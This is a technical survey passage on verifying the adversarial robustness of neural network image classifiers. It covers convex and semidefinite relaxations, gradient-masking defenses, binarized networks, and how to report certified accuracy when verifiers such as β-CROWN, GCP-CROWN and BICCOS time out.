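MILP gave exact answers only for the networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. On the others it often timed out, but its results still proved that the triangle bound was loose. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, MILP certified at least 2,700 more test images than the best triangle bound. More computing power or a better algorithm would not help a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately, because the best triangle bound is already the tightest that any such method can achieve.

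For the networks with certified training, the best triangle bound failed to certify only 1% to 3% of the safe images, while Wong and Kolter's fast bound failed on 5% at ε = 0.1 and 28% at ε = 0.4. Most of the looseness therefore came from the fast algorithm rather than from the triangle. Salman and colleagues gave this improvement little weight, partly because the networks trained for large ε are poor classifiers. The one for ε = 0.4 misclassifies 68% of unaltered digits. Their conclusion that even the best triangle bound stays loose nevertheless holds much better for ordinary and adversarially trained networks than for those with certified training.

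In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues measured certified radii on ten images per dataset. They had no exact distances for these networks, so they compared the radii with the distance at which PGD first succeeded. For MNIST, each cell below gives the mean certified radius from the best triangle bound, followed by the mean PGD distance.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
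|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 100 | 0.016 / 0.028 | 0.044 / 0.081 | 0.085 / 0.118 |
| Nine of 100 | 0.014 / 0.031 | 0.025 / 0.095 | 0.074 / 0.104 |
| Nine of 500 | 0.017 / 0.046 | 0.029 / 0.129 | not tested |
| Small convolutional | 0.019 / 0.053 | 0.086 / 0.155 | 0.161 / 0.227 |

The gap between the PGD distance and the certified radius was largest on the deep, adversarially trained networks. With adversarial training, the PGD distance was 1.9 times the certified radius for two layers of 100 units and 3.7 times for nine. With certified training, the ratio was 1.4 at both depths, so the gap need not grow with depth if training keeps the bounds tight.

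PGD's error accounts for part of each gap, but it is probably too small to explain the largest ones. In Marro and Lombardi's exact measurements on small MNIST networks, PGD overestimated distances by about 11%. If it did the same on the adversarially trained network with nine layers of 500 units, the true distance would still be about four times the certified radius.

On CIFAR-10, certified training did not clearly narrow the gap between the certified radius and the PGD distance. The median gap was 32% to 43% of the PGD distance on networks with certified training and 25% to 43% on adversarially trained ones. This is probably because certified training made the bounds tight at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), while the certified radii (0.05 to 0.09) and the distances at which PGD first succeeded (0.10 to 0.16) were both larger.

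### Ways past the ceiling

The triangle bounds a ReLU's output using only the range of that ReLU's input. In the two-input example, this ignores the fact that the ReLU's output cannot exceed 1 − x₂, because x₁ is at most 1. Adding y ≤ 1 − x₂ to the linear program reduces the bound from 1.5 to 1, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this type, which relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Its fast algorithm proved safety more often than the best possible triangle bound. The triangle's limit therefore comes from considering only the range of each ReLU's input, and a verifier can overcome it while still handling one ReLU at a time.

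Multi-neuron relaxations also use inequalities that link the outputs of several ReLUs. Computing these inequalities for a whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small set of ReLUs. They choose the set with the rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which ReLU to split next, since those rules are already designed to find ReLUs whose relaxation is too loose. Adding the method to the complete verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks and reduced the running time by 17%.

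Cutting planes are another kind of added inequality, and they remove part of the relaxed set but none of the outputs that the network can produce. MILP solvers generate them routinely. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes cuts from a solver and adds them to a much faster verifier that passes linear bounds backwards through the network. The cuts can link ReLUs in any layers, whereas earlier multi-neuron methods mostly linked those in one layer or two neighbouring ones.

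Semidefinite relaxations describe the ReLU by three conditions, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, which together hold exactly when y = max(z, 0). The third contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot handle. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and requires only that the square of any weighted sum, computed from these new variables, be at least zero. This preserves some information about how the units in a layer vary together. Giving each unit a separate range loses this information. The result is often much tighter than the triangle, though Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one unit.

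On MNIST networks with a single hidden layer of 500 units, Maleki and Adibi needed an average of five and a half hours per image to compute a semidefinite certificate. The full version proved 88% of the images safe, but without the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z the share fell to 42%. Restoring y ≥ 0 alone brought it back to 88% in less than half the time the full version took.

None of these methods removes the ceiling. Mao and colleagues proved, with computer-checked proofs, that every convex relaxation of this general kind fails on some networks, even one that uses the smallest possible convex set for an entire layer. In their example, the possible outputs (u₁, u₂) of the first ReLU layer form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these outputs must also contain (1, 1), the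 midpoint between the two far ends, which the layer cannot produce. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 on the real outputs, so the relaxation's lower bound is at least 1 too low. Larger weights in the last layer can make the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem either, unless the relaxation covers every layer of the network at once, which is as hard as exact verification. Branch and bound can solve it by dividing the inputs until each piece has a convex set of outputs at every layer, which makes the layer-wide relaxation exact on each piece. Mao and colleagues also proved that this relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a relaxation of separate ReLUs, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each piece takes longer to bound, so the verifier is not necessarily faster.

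### Tight on one network, loose on another

A certificate's looseness depends on a network's weights, not only on the function it computes. Mao and colleagues proved that any continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a ReLU network for which the layer-wide relaxation is exact, but the same function written with other weights can get a very loose bound. Certified training adjusts the weights to suit one bound, which then tends to be tight on the trained network, but a bound that wasn't used in training may still be loose.

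The network with one layer of 500 units shows how large the difference can be. Salman and colleagues list it as adversarially trained, but they took it from the collection of Tjeng and colleagues, who record that its designers trained it with a semidefinite bound. The designers' certificate proved that its error at ε = 0.1 is at most 34.77%, whereas the best triangle bound is 60.14% and Wong and Kolter's is 67.50%. The designers' certificate also proved safety for 372 images on which the MILP verifier had timed out.

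Maleki and Adibi tested this mismatch in 2026 by comparing two MNIST networks of the same size at ε = 0.1. The first was trained with Wong and Kolter's linear bound, and the second, apparently the same 500-unit network, with a semidefinite bound. The linear certificate proved 82% of the images safe on the first network and 42% on the second. A separate semidefinite certificate, which neither network had been trained for, proved 88% safe on both. PGD attacks succeeded on 12% of the images for the first network and 10% for the second, so the true robust accuracy on these images is exactly 88% for the first and between 88% and 90% for the second. The linear certificate therefore missed 7% of the safe images on the network trained for it and more than half on the other. Comparing the networks by the linear certificate alone would make the first look about twice as robust as the second.

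The test was small, probably about 50 images, since all the reported shares are multiples of 2%. On the full test set, the MILP verifier found an error of at least 14.36% for the 500-unit network, so its robust accuracy there cannot be as high as 88%. However, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between 42% and 88%, because both certificates covered the same images.

Using different relaxations for training and verification does less harm when the verifier's is tighter. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that certified training usually relies on interval arithmetic, which is loose but easy to optimise, while complete verifiers use tighter relaxations. Any property proved by interval arithmetic can also be proved with the triangle relaxation, because the triangle allows only outputs that the interval also allows, but a property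 proved with a semidefinite bound may not be provable with the triangle.

The tightness of methods based on semidefinite relaxations can also depend on how the network was trained. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the l2 norm, under which the allowed changes to an image form a ball. Each layer's weights stretch and tilt this ball into an ellipsoid. An earlier fast method replaced the tilted ellipsoid with a larger one aligned to the axes. The replacement is only slightly too large on networks trained so that their outputs change slowly with the input, but it can be far too large on other networks. The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, it raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods. The networks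 were the same, so all of that gain was robustness that the earlier certificates had failed to prove.

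## Defenses that block gradient attacks without being robust

PGD misses some adversarial examples on ordinary ReLU networks and most of them on some defended networks. A gradient attack works only if the gradient of the loss points towards an adversarial example. Some defenses remove or scramble the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so the network looks robust until someone tries a different kind of attack.

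### How gradients disappear

Multiplying the logits by a constant can be enough to block a gradient attack without making the network more robust. In the network with one input and one ReLU, the correct logit leads by 1 at the original input x = 0, and the nearest adversarial example is at −0.3. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead, and its slope at 0 is 2/(1 + e), or about 0.54. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 changes the slope to 2,000/(1 + e¹⁰⁰⁰), roughly 10⁻⁴³¹, which a computer stores as zero, so a gradient attack that starts at 0 no longer moves. The multiplication doesn't change which logit is larger at any x, so the nearest adversarial example is still at −0.3.

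A complete verifier gives the same answer for both networks. It searches for an x where the lead is zero or less, and 1,000·m(x) ≤ 0 exactly when m(x) ≤ 0. It rules out a region by bounding the lead there, so a flat loss doesn't matter. Some exact searches start from the result of a gradient attack, but a poor start only adds queries.

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of useless gradients in defenses and a way for attackers to get around each. Some defenses contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixels. The attacker runs that step normally but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. Other defenses randomise the input or the network, so the gradient changes every time, and the attacker averages it over many random draws. A third group feeds a computation's output back into itself many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.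 The attacker uses a change of variables to bypass the loop.

Gradients can also be misleading when no defense was designed to hide them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls gradients masked if their direction does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. By that definition, the one-input network masks its gradient even before the multiplication, because following the slope from 0 leads to 0.5. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that training against the single-step attack at ε = 8/255 is unstable and sometimes produces a network that relies on masking.

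### Binarized networks and the early claims

A binarized network restricts its weights and the outputs of its units to two values, usually +1 and −1. Each value then takes one bit instead of 32, which suits phones and other small devices. Each unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum, a function that is flat except for one jump, so the true gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. Training programs and gradient attacks therefore both use a substitute gradient, computed as if the sign function were a straight line between −1 and 1.

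In 2017, binarizing a network looked like a defense. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, ran the single-step attack on MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. Their largest binarized network kept 78% accuracy, while an ordinary network of the same size kept 17%.

Their other tests cast doubt on this result. The logits of a binarized network were about four times as large as usual, which flattens the loss as in the example above. When they added a small learned scaling factor inside the network, accuracy under attack fell to 16%. They also attacked both original networks with images made on a separate substitute network, without using the target's gradients. The binarized network then had an accuracy of 39% and the ordinary one 73%. An attacker who knows the weights can also use a substitute network, so the binarized network's higher accuracy of 78% against the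 attack that used its own gradients means that those gradients were misleading. Galloway and colleagues suspected that plain binarized networks mask gradients through large logits and the jumps in the sign function.

The most resistant networks tested redrew the binary weights of one layer at random each time they ran. After 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, the smallest of these kept 71% accuracy, while no ordinary network kept more than about 2%. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy had dropped to 38%, and there is no evidence that the decline would have stopped there.

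*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) found the same pattern on much larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one fully binarized network kept 78.01% accuracy against PGD with one random start and 59.26% with 20 random starts. The ordinary version kept 0.04% and 0% under the same attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan then multiplied the binarized network's logits by a constant chosen to restore the gradient. If the constant is too large, the loss is flat, and if it is too small, the gradient shrinks along with the logits. A suitable constant left every predicted label unchanged and let gradient attacks succeed on nearly every image, which exposed the network's lack of robustness without a verifier.

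### Searches that do not follow the gradient

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, did use a solver. They wrote the network as a MILP in which a 0-or-1 variable h records the sign of each unit's weighted sum a:

a ≤ U·h and a ≥ L·(1 − h),

where L and U are bounds on a. Setting h = 1 forces a to be at least 0, and h = 0 forces it to be at most 0. The solver then looks for the allowed change that most increases the runner-up label's lead over the predicted one.

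For a network with two layers of 100 units and ε = 0.01, the solver found the best possible change for every test image, in 27 seconds on average. On small networks like this, Khalil and colleagues found that a repeated version of the single-step attack often fell well short of the best change. With 200 units per layer, the average time rose to 777 seconds, and for larger networks or larger values of ε, most runs reached the half-hour time limit.

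They therefore built a faster attack, IProp, which works backwards through the network. It chooses target signs for the last layer, solves a small MILP to find signs in the previous layer that would produce them, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. It found adversarial examples for more images than the gradient attack did on nearly every network and perturbation limit they tried. But as *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) notes, IProp cannot prove an image safe, so its results showed that gradient attacks had missed adversarial examples but not how many remained.

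Established attacks also overestimated the robustness of a ReLU network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST to resist l∞ changes. Croce and colleagues attacked this network with changes measured in l2. On 500 images at an l2 limit of 2, the strongest established attack, PGD with 10,000 restarts, left 53.6% accuracy. Croce and colleagues' search through the network's linear regions left 3.2%. The training was a real defense under l∞, and the established attacks failed under a norm it was not designed for.

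That comparison was only between attacks. A year earlier, *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) compared an early version of the search with exact answers from a MILP solver, in a much smaller test on 50 MNIST images and two networks with 50 and 65 hidden units. The search found the minimal l2 distortion every time. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave distances that were 2.7% too long on average for one network and 6.9% for the other, and about 45% too long in the worst case for each. The later version of the search samples regions differently and solves each one only approximately, so its accuracy on large networks is unproven. The 3.2% figure does not depend on that accuracy, because every adversarial example behind it is genuine.

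### Exact robust accuracy of binarized networks

Binarized networks defeat gradients, but they suit exact search. Suppose a unit has n inputs, of which k match the sign of their weight. Each match adds 1 to the weighted sum and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the sum is 2k − n. With an added constant b, the unit outputs +1 exactly when

k ≥ (n − b)/2.

With five inputs and b = −0.5, at least three must match. Even when b is a decimal, the rule only requires a minimum whole number of matches, so a solver can handle it with logic alone.

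In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) wrote a whole binarized network as a formula in true-or-false variables. They gave the formula to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. On one five-layer network, the solver reached an answer for up to 95% of the images they considered.

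In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) modified a SAT solver to handle the counts directly and trained networks to suit it. They obtained the first exact l∞ robust accuracies for convolutional binarized networks, over the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The table compares the smaller of their two architectures with ReLU networks of the same shape, whose results they took from Xiao and colleagues. As before, a range means that some queries timed out. The shares missed are calculated from these accuracies and exclude images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation.

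| Dataset and ε | Binarized: PGD / exact | Share PGD missed | ReLU: PGD / exact | Share PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93.47% / 89.29% | 51% | 95.13% / 94.33–94.38% | 17–18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.70% / 66.42% | 51% | 92.05% / 80.68–81.70% | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 33.70% / 26.13% | 37% | 49.92% / 45.93–47.79% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 24.60% / 18.93% | 30% | 26.78% / 20.27–22.74% | 23–32% |

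The binarized network is less robust than the ReLU network in every row, the opposite of what the first attacks suggested. PGD missed half the vulnerable images on the binarized MNIST networks, but at ε = 0.3 it missed even more on the ReLU network. A wide gap between PGD and exact verification therefore does not by itself show that binarization is the cause.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Jia and Rinard changed only the substitute gradient. They trained the larger architecture adversarially on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and ran PGD with the same substitute in training and testing.

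| Substitute gradient | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off sharply beyond −1 and 1 | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Fades smoothly | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Fades smoothly, retuned each epoch to make PGD stronger | 24.69% | 20.08% |

The third network is more robust than the second by over five points, but PGD's figures put them about equal, with the second slightly ahead. Adversarial training rewards a network for anything that makes PGD fail, and when the substitute gradient is poor, that probably includes making the gradient less useful. Jia and Rinard trained each network only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

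PGD also ranked two networks in the wrong order at 2/255. The network trained for 2/255 kept 38.22% accuracy under PGD and the one trained for 8/255 kept 32.45%, but their exact robust accuracies are 30.49% and 31.20%. The widest gap between PGD and exact accuracy appeared when Jia and Rinard tested a large MNIST network at ε = 0.3 that had been trained for ε = 0.1. It kept 86.98% accuracy against PGD, but its exact robust accuracy is about 40%.

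### What an audit has to assume

A complete verifier measures the robustness of a mathematical function. Using it to judge a defense requires three assumptions: the function matches the defense as deployed, a copy small enough to verify works by the same mechanism as the original, and the disputed claim is about the network that was tested. If the verifier finds an adversarial example, anyone can run that input through the deployed system to check whether the function matches it there, but a proof of safety can't be checked this way.

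**Input preprocessing.** A verifier must include every step between the image and the label. Jia and Rinard's MNIST networks first round each pixel to a multiple of 0.61. A fully black pixel therefore stays black after any change of up to 0.3, whatever the attack, which makes the network more robust. But a pixel near the boundary between two levels can jump by 0.61 after a tiny change. A verifier that left out the rounding could therefore overestimate or underestimate the network's robustness.

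Rounding is easy to encode, and so are cropping and fixed-weight blurring, which are linear. Narodytska and colleagues point out that a solver could check whether swapping the order of two such transformations ever changes the label. Defenses that clean the image with a second large network or a long optimisation loop are usually too big to encode. An attacker can often treat the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged, because it is designed to change clean images very little.

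**Randomised defenses.** A verifier needs a fixed function, but a network that redraws its weights is a different function each time. Suppose a defense picks one of ten networks at random. Each has an adversarial example for a certain image, but no single change to the image fools more than three of them. Verifying the networks separately would make the image look completely unprotected, even though an attacker with one try succeeds at most 30% of the time. The verifier would have to encode all ten networks together and find the largest number that a single change can fool. That is possible for ten small networks, but not for a layer with thousands of random weights.

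**Detectors.** Some defenses reject suspicious inputs, so an attack succeeds only if the input is both misclassified and accepted. The verifier can check such a defense if it can encode the detector as well as the classifier. Jia and Rinard verified a pair of MNIST networks that rejects any image on which the two disagree. At ε = 0.3, an attacker could force an accepted error on 17.21% of images, compared with 33.58% for the small network alone and 22.41% for the large one. The pair's ordinary accuracy was 93.32%, three points below the large network's. Much of the gain comes from rejecting images. The pair accepts an image and labels it correctly under every allowed change only if both networks are robust on it, and the small network is robust on only 66.42% of images.

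If a defense hides gradients because its computation is very deep, a copy shallow enough to verify may have usable gradients. Exact verification would still show whether the defense made the copy more robust, but not whether it improves robustness only in the full-size network.

The audits of binarized networks also run into this problem. Jia and Rinard could verify their larger architecture only after training it to keep the counts low. Without that step, 65% of the queries on a sample of 40 MNIST images were still unfinished after an hour. The extra training also lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.88% to 96.26%, so the exact figures describe networks that were altered to make verification easier. No one verified the networks of Galloway and colleagues, which kept ordinary weights in their first layer. The exact results therefore refute the claim that a network that survives PGD must be robust,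 but they do not give the true accuracy of the networks that prompted it.

### How broken defenses actually fell

Stronger attacks, not verifiers, exposed most of the well-known failures. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues used such attacks to break defenses, and Carlini and Wagner used them to evade ten earlier detectors, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts. Researchers can run these attacks on the full-size defense, including ImageNet networks that no complete verifier could handle.

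Cheap checks can also raise the alarm. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the weights beats one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising ε does not make the attack more successful.

Galloway and colleagues' figures of 39% and 78% clearly show the second sign. But gradients can be masked without producing these signs. When Gupta and Ajanthan raised ε on a binarized network, PGD succeeded more often, as it should, even though other checks showed masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating the list as conclusive, particularly for defenses that add random noise.

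Exact verification helps most where attacks stop making progress. Athalye and colleagues could reduce the accuracy of one MNIST defense only to 55%. They argued that its underlying principle gives no protection and that their attack failed because of imperfections in the defense, but an attack cannot establish how much of the 55% is real robustness. For the binarized networks that Jia and Rinard trained, the solver determined whether each image had an adversarial example. It also found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Using these in the last ten epochs of training raised exact robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 20.08% to 22.55%.

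An attack also cannot show that a defense works, whereas exact searches on a small digit classifier showed that adversarial training worked there. For binarized networks, readers can now check such a result without trusting the solver. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a SAT solver that produces a proof for each image it finds safe, and a separate, formally verified program checks the proof.

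## Reporting robust accuracy when the verifier runs out of time

A complete verifier gives an exact robust accuracy only if it settles every image. On most networks that nobody trained for easy verification, it runs out of time on some of them, and the result is a range. Suppose that of N test images the verifier proves S safe and T stay unresolved. The remaining images have known adversarial examples or are wrong before any change. Then

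S/N ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ (S + T)/N.

The lower bound counts every unresolved image as unsafe, and the upper bound counts them all as safe. If both bounds use every verdict, they differ by exactly the unresolved share, T/N. But papers often take the upper bound from an attack alone, and the gap can then also include images for which the verifier found an adversarial example that the attack missed. A report therefore needs both bounds and the unresolved share, which shows how much of the gap comes from searches that did not finish.

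### Combining verdicts image by image

Tjeng and colleagues measured their widest range of adversarial error on the MNIST network with one layer of 500 units, trained with a semidefinite bound. At ε = 0.1 and with 1,200 seconds of solving time per image, 1,436 of the 10,000 test images were unsafe and 1,645 were unresolved, so the adversarial error is between 14.36% and 30.81%.

The designers' certificate gives a looser bound of 34.77%, but it proves 372 of the 1,645 unresolved images robust. Counting those images as safe lowers the top of the range to 30.81 − 3.72 = 27.09% and the unresolved share from 16.45% to 12.73%.

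The two verifiers failed on different images, which the totals don't show. Readers can combine the results, because an image counts as safe if any sound verifier proves it safe, and as unsafe if any method finds a genuine adversarial example. They need the verdict for each image to do this, so a list of verdicts is more useful than two percentages.

### Seven networks and three verifiers

The best record of how such ranges shrink comes from seven networks that verifier developers have tested repeatedly since 2020. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, trained them without any step to make verification easier. One classifies MNIST digits and six classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The small architecture has about 200,000 weights and 10,000 units, and the large one about 2 million weights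 and 20,000 units. Some networks had plain adversarial training, while the "mixed" ones minimised the average of the ordinary and adversarial losses. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with a perturbation limit of either 2.2/255 or 4.4/255 and are tested at 2/255. The MNIST network has a limit of 0.3 in both training and testing.

Dathathri and colleagues used semidefinite certificates to certify 43.4% of images on the MNIST network, compared with 0.2% for a linear relaxation. Computing a certificate for one image and one wrong label took up to three hours on a graphics processor. Later verifiers get better results in minutes by running branch and bound on a graphics processor.

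*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how fast bounds can use the constraints that branch and bound adds. When branch and bound fixes a ReLU as "on", the ReLU's input z must be at least 0 in that branch. Earlier fast bounds could not use this fact, so each split tightened them less than it should have. β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead minus β·z, where β is any number that is at least 0. Since z is not negative in the branch, subtracting β·z cannot increase the value, so the result is also a valid lower bound on the lead for every β. The program then adjusts β by gradient steps to raise the bound, and it can do this for thousands of branches at once.

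GCP-CROWN, the method in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, adds a MILP solver's cutting planes to β-CROWN. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), makes its own cuts out of branches it has already settled. Suppose it has proved that no adversarial example exists when ReLUs 1 and 2 are on and ReLU 3 is off. With a = 1 for on and a = 0 for off, the cut

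a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1

rules out that combination and no other. BICCOS then tests whether the proof still works without some of the ReLUs. If it does not need ReLU 2, the cut becomes a₁ − a₃ ≤ 0, which rules out twice as many combinations. Every unfinished branch can use the new cut.

The table gives the certified accuracy each paper reports for its own method. Each result covers 200 test images, so one image is half a percentage point. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS had 200 seconds, and β-CROWN apparently had three minutes. The last column is the PGD accuracy minus the certified accuracy of BICCOS, in percentage points.

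| Network and training | PGD accuracy | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Unresolved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarial | 76.5% | 70.5% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial, 2.2/255 | 50.0% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial, 4.4/255 | 49.5% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed, 2.2/255 | 53.0% | 41.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 4.5 |
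| CIFAR-10, small, mixed, 4.4/255 | 57.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 56.0% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large, adversarial, 2.2/255 | 65.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large, adversarial, 4.4/255 | 63.5% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 1.5 |

The seven networks give 1,400 pairs of network and image. β-CROWN left at most 124 of them unresolved, GCP-CROWN at most 71, and BICCOS at most 42. Half of BICCOS's 42 belong to one network, the large one trained at 2.2/255. These figures date from January 2025, and newer verifiers may have resolved more.

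All of this progress came from raising the lower bound. The PGD accuracies are the same in all three papers, so either the verifiers found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, or the papers left them out of the upper bound. A stronger attack, such as the branch-and-bound attack of Zhang and colleagues, might still lower that bound.

For the MNIST network, BICCOS certified 75.5% of the 200 images with its default settings, which automatically turn solver cuts and a preliminary search over several trees on or off. With only its own cuts, it certified 76.5%. This equals the PGD accuracy, so the exact robust accuracy on these images is 76.5%.

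With 200 images, the sampling error is about six or seven percentage points in each direction, while unresolved images leave a gap of at most 4.5 points between the bounds on every network except one. For all but that one, running the verifier on more images would reduce the uncertainty more than running it longer on the same 200. For the exception, sampling error and unresolved images together give a range of roughly 48% to 72% for robust accuracy on new images.

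Comparisons between papers can also mislead when the samples differ. Later papers list the certified accuracies from Dathathri and colleagues beside PGD accuracies for their own 200 images. One of those certified accuracies is 43.4%, which must come from a different set of images because 43.4% of 200 is not a whole number. Subtracting it from the later PGD accuracy of 76.5% would mix two samples. On the original sample, the PGD accuracy was 80.0%. Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem with PRIMA, a rival verifier. Its developers had reported a better result for the small mixed network on a selection of 100 images, but the same command certified only 37.5% of the 200 images.

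The unresolved share depends on more than network size. On 1,000 MNIST images, Wang and colleagues could only place the robust accuracy of a network with eight layers of 100 units between 62.0% and 82.0%. For a much larger CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, the range was 51.6% to 55.0%. On competition benchmarks with networks of up to 31.6 million weights, BICCOS proved 125 of the 168 CIFAR-100 problems that might be provable, and 140 of 157 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

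### What a single number hides

Reporting only the certified accuracy counts every unresolved image as unsafe. The large CIFAR-10 network trained at 4.4/255 has a higher certified accuracy than the one trained at 2.2/255 (62.0% compared with 54.5%) but a lower PGD accuracy (63.5% compared with 65.0%). Each network's robust accuracy lies between its certified and PGD accuracies, so either network could be more robust on these images. The first network's higher certified accuracy may only mean that it is easier to verify. Dathathri and colleagues noticed that training with a larger limit made networks easier to verify at a smaller one, whichever verifier they used.

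The same comparison can be decided for the small mixed networks, because their ranges don't overlap. The network trained at 4.4/255 has a robust accuracy of at least 56.0%, and the one trained at 2.2/255 has at most 53.0%. With β-CROWN the two ranges still overlapped, and GCP-CROWN was the first of the three methods to separate them.

Changing a network can also shrink the unresolved share without making the network more robust. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights in the 500-unit MNIST network to zero, because a sparser network gives the solver a smaller problem. They set a quarter of the output layer's weights to zero and varied the share set to zero in the first layer.

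| First-layer weights removed | Ordinary error | Adversarial error | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18% | 14.36–30.81% | 16.45% |
| 50% | 4.22% | 14.60–25.25% | 10.65% |
| 80% | 4.22% | 15.03–18.26% | 3.23% |
| 90% | 4.93% | 17.97–18.76% | 0.79% |

The only clear gain from removing 80% of the weights is that the solver finishes more often. The sparser network could be more robust than the original or slightly less so. Its adversarial error appears to fall from 30.81% to 18.26% if unresolved images count as unsafe, but the number of images with known adversarial examples rises.

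Dropping the unresolved images gives the correct robust accuracy only if they are safe as often as the resolved ones. The result, S divided by the number of resolved images, looks like a reasonable compromise because it always lies between the two bounds. On the MNIST network in the suite, β-CROWN proved 141 images safe and left 12 unresolved, and the other 47 were unsafe. Dropping the 12 gives 141/188 = 75.0%. The later exact result of 76.5% shows that all 12 were safe.

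The result of dropping images also depends on the verifier. For the same images and the same large network, trained at 2.2/255, it is 57.1% with β-CROWN and 60.9% with BICCOS.

### Solvers, hardware and settings

Even with the same encoding and time limit, different solvers can give different bounds. Tjeng and colleagues used three MILP solvers, the commercial Gurobi and the open-source Cbc and GLPK, to verify the MNIST network whose exact error at ε = 0.1 is 4.38%.

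| Method | Adversarial error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 3.5 seconds |
| Cbc | 4.30–4.82% | 18.9 seconds |
| GLPK | 3.50–7.30% | 35.8 seconds |
| PGD and the earlier certificate | 4.11–5.82% | not given |

With GLPK, the complete verifier gave worse lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy than a fast attack combined with an incomplete certificate. A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every image eventually, but it may not do so within 20 minutes. It therefore makes sense to run the faster methods on every image first and use the complete verifier only on those they leave undecided.

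Verifiers differ even more on the MNIST network from the reused suite. Wang and colleagues found that Wong and Kolter's fast bound certified none of the 200 images and the triangle relaxation certified 14% at best, while the exact figure is 76.5%. Extra time does not make up for a weak method. On the large CIFAR-10 network trained at 2.2/255, *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* reports verified accuracy of 27.0% for a MILP solver given tight starting bounds and 600 seconds, and 48.5% for GCP-CROWN given 200 seconds.

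The number of timeouts can depend on hardware, because a faster machine can search more within the same time limit. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on 100 problems for each of three small CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. On one network, a single processor core explored an average of 7,886 branches per problem and timed out on 4% of the problems, while a graphics processor explored 208,018 and timed out on 3%. On another, the graphics processor reduced timeouts from 4% to 2%. On the easiest network, neither timed out.

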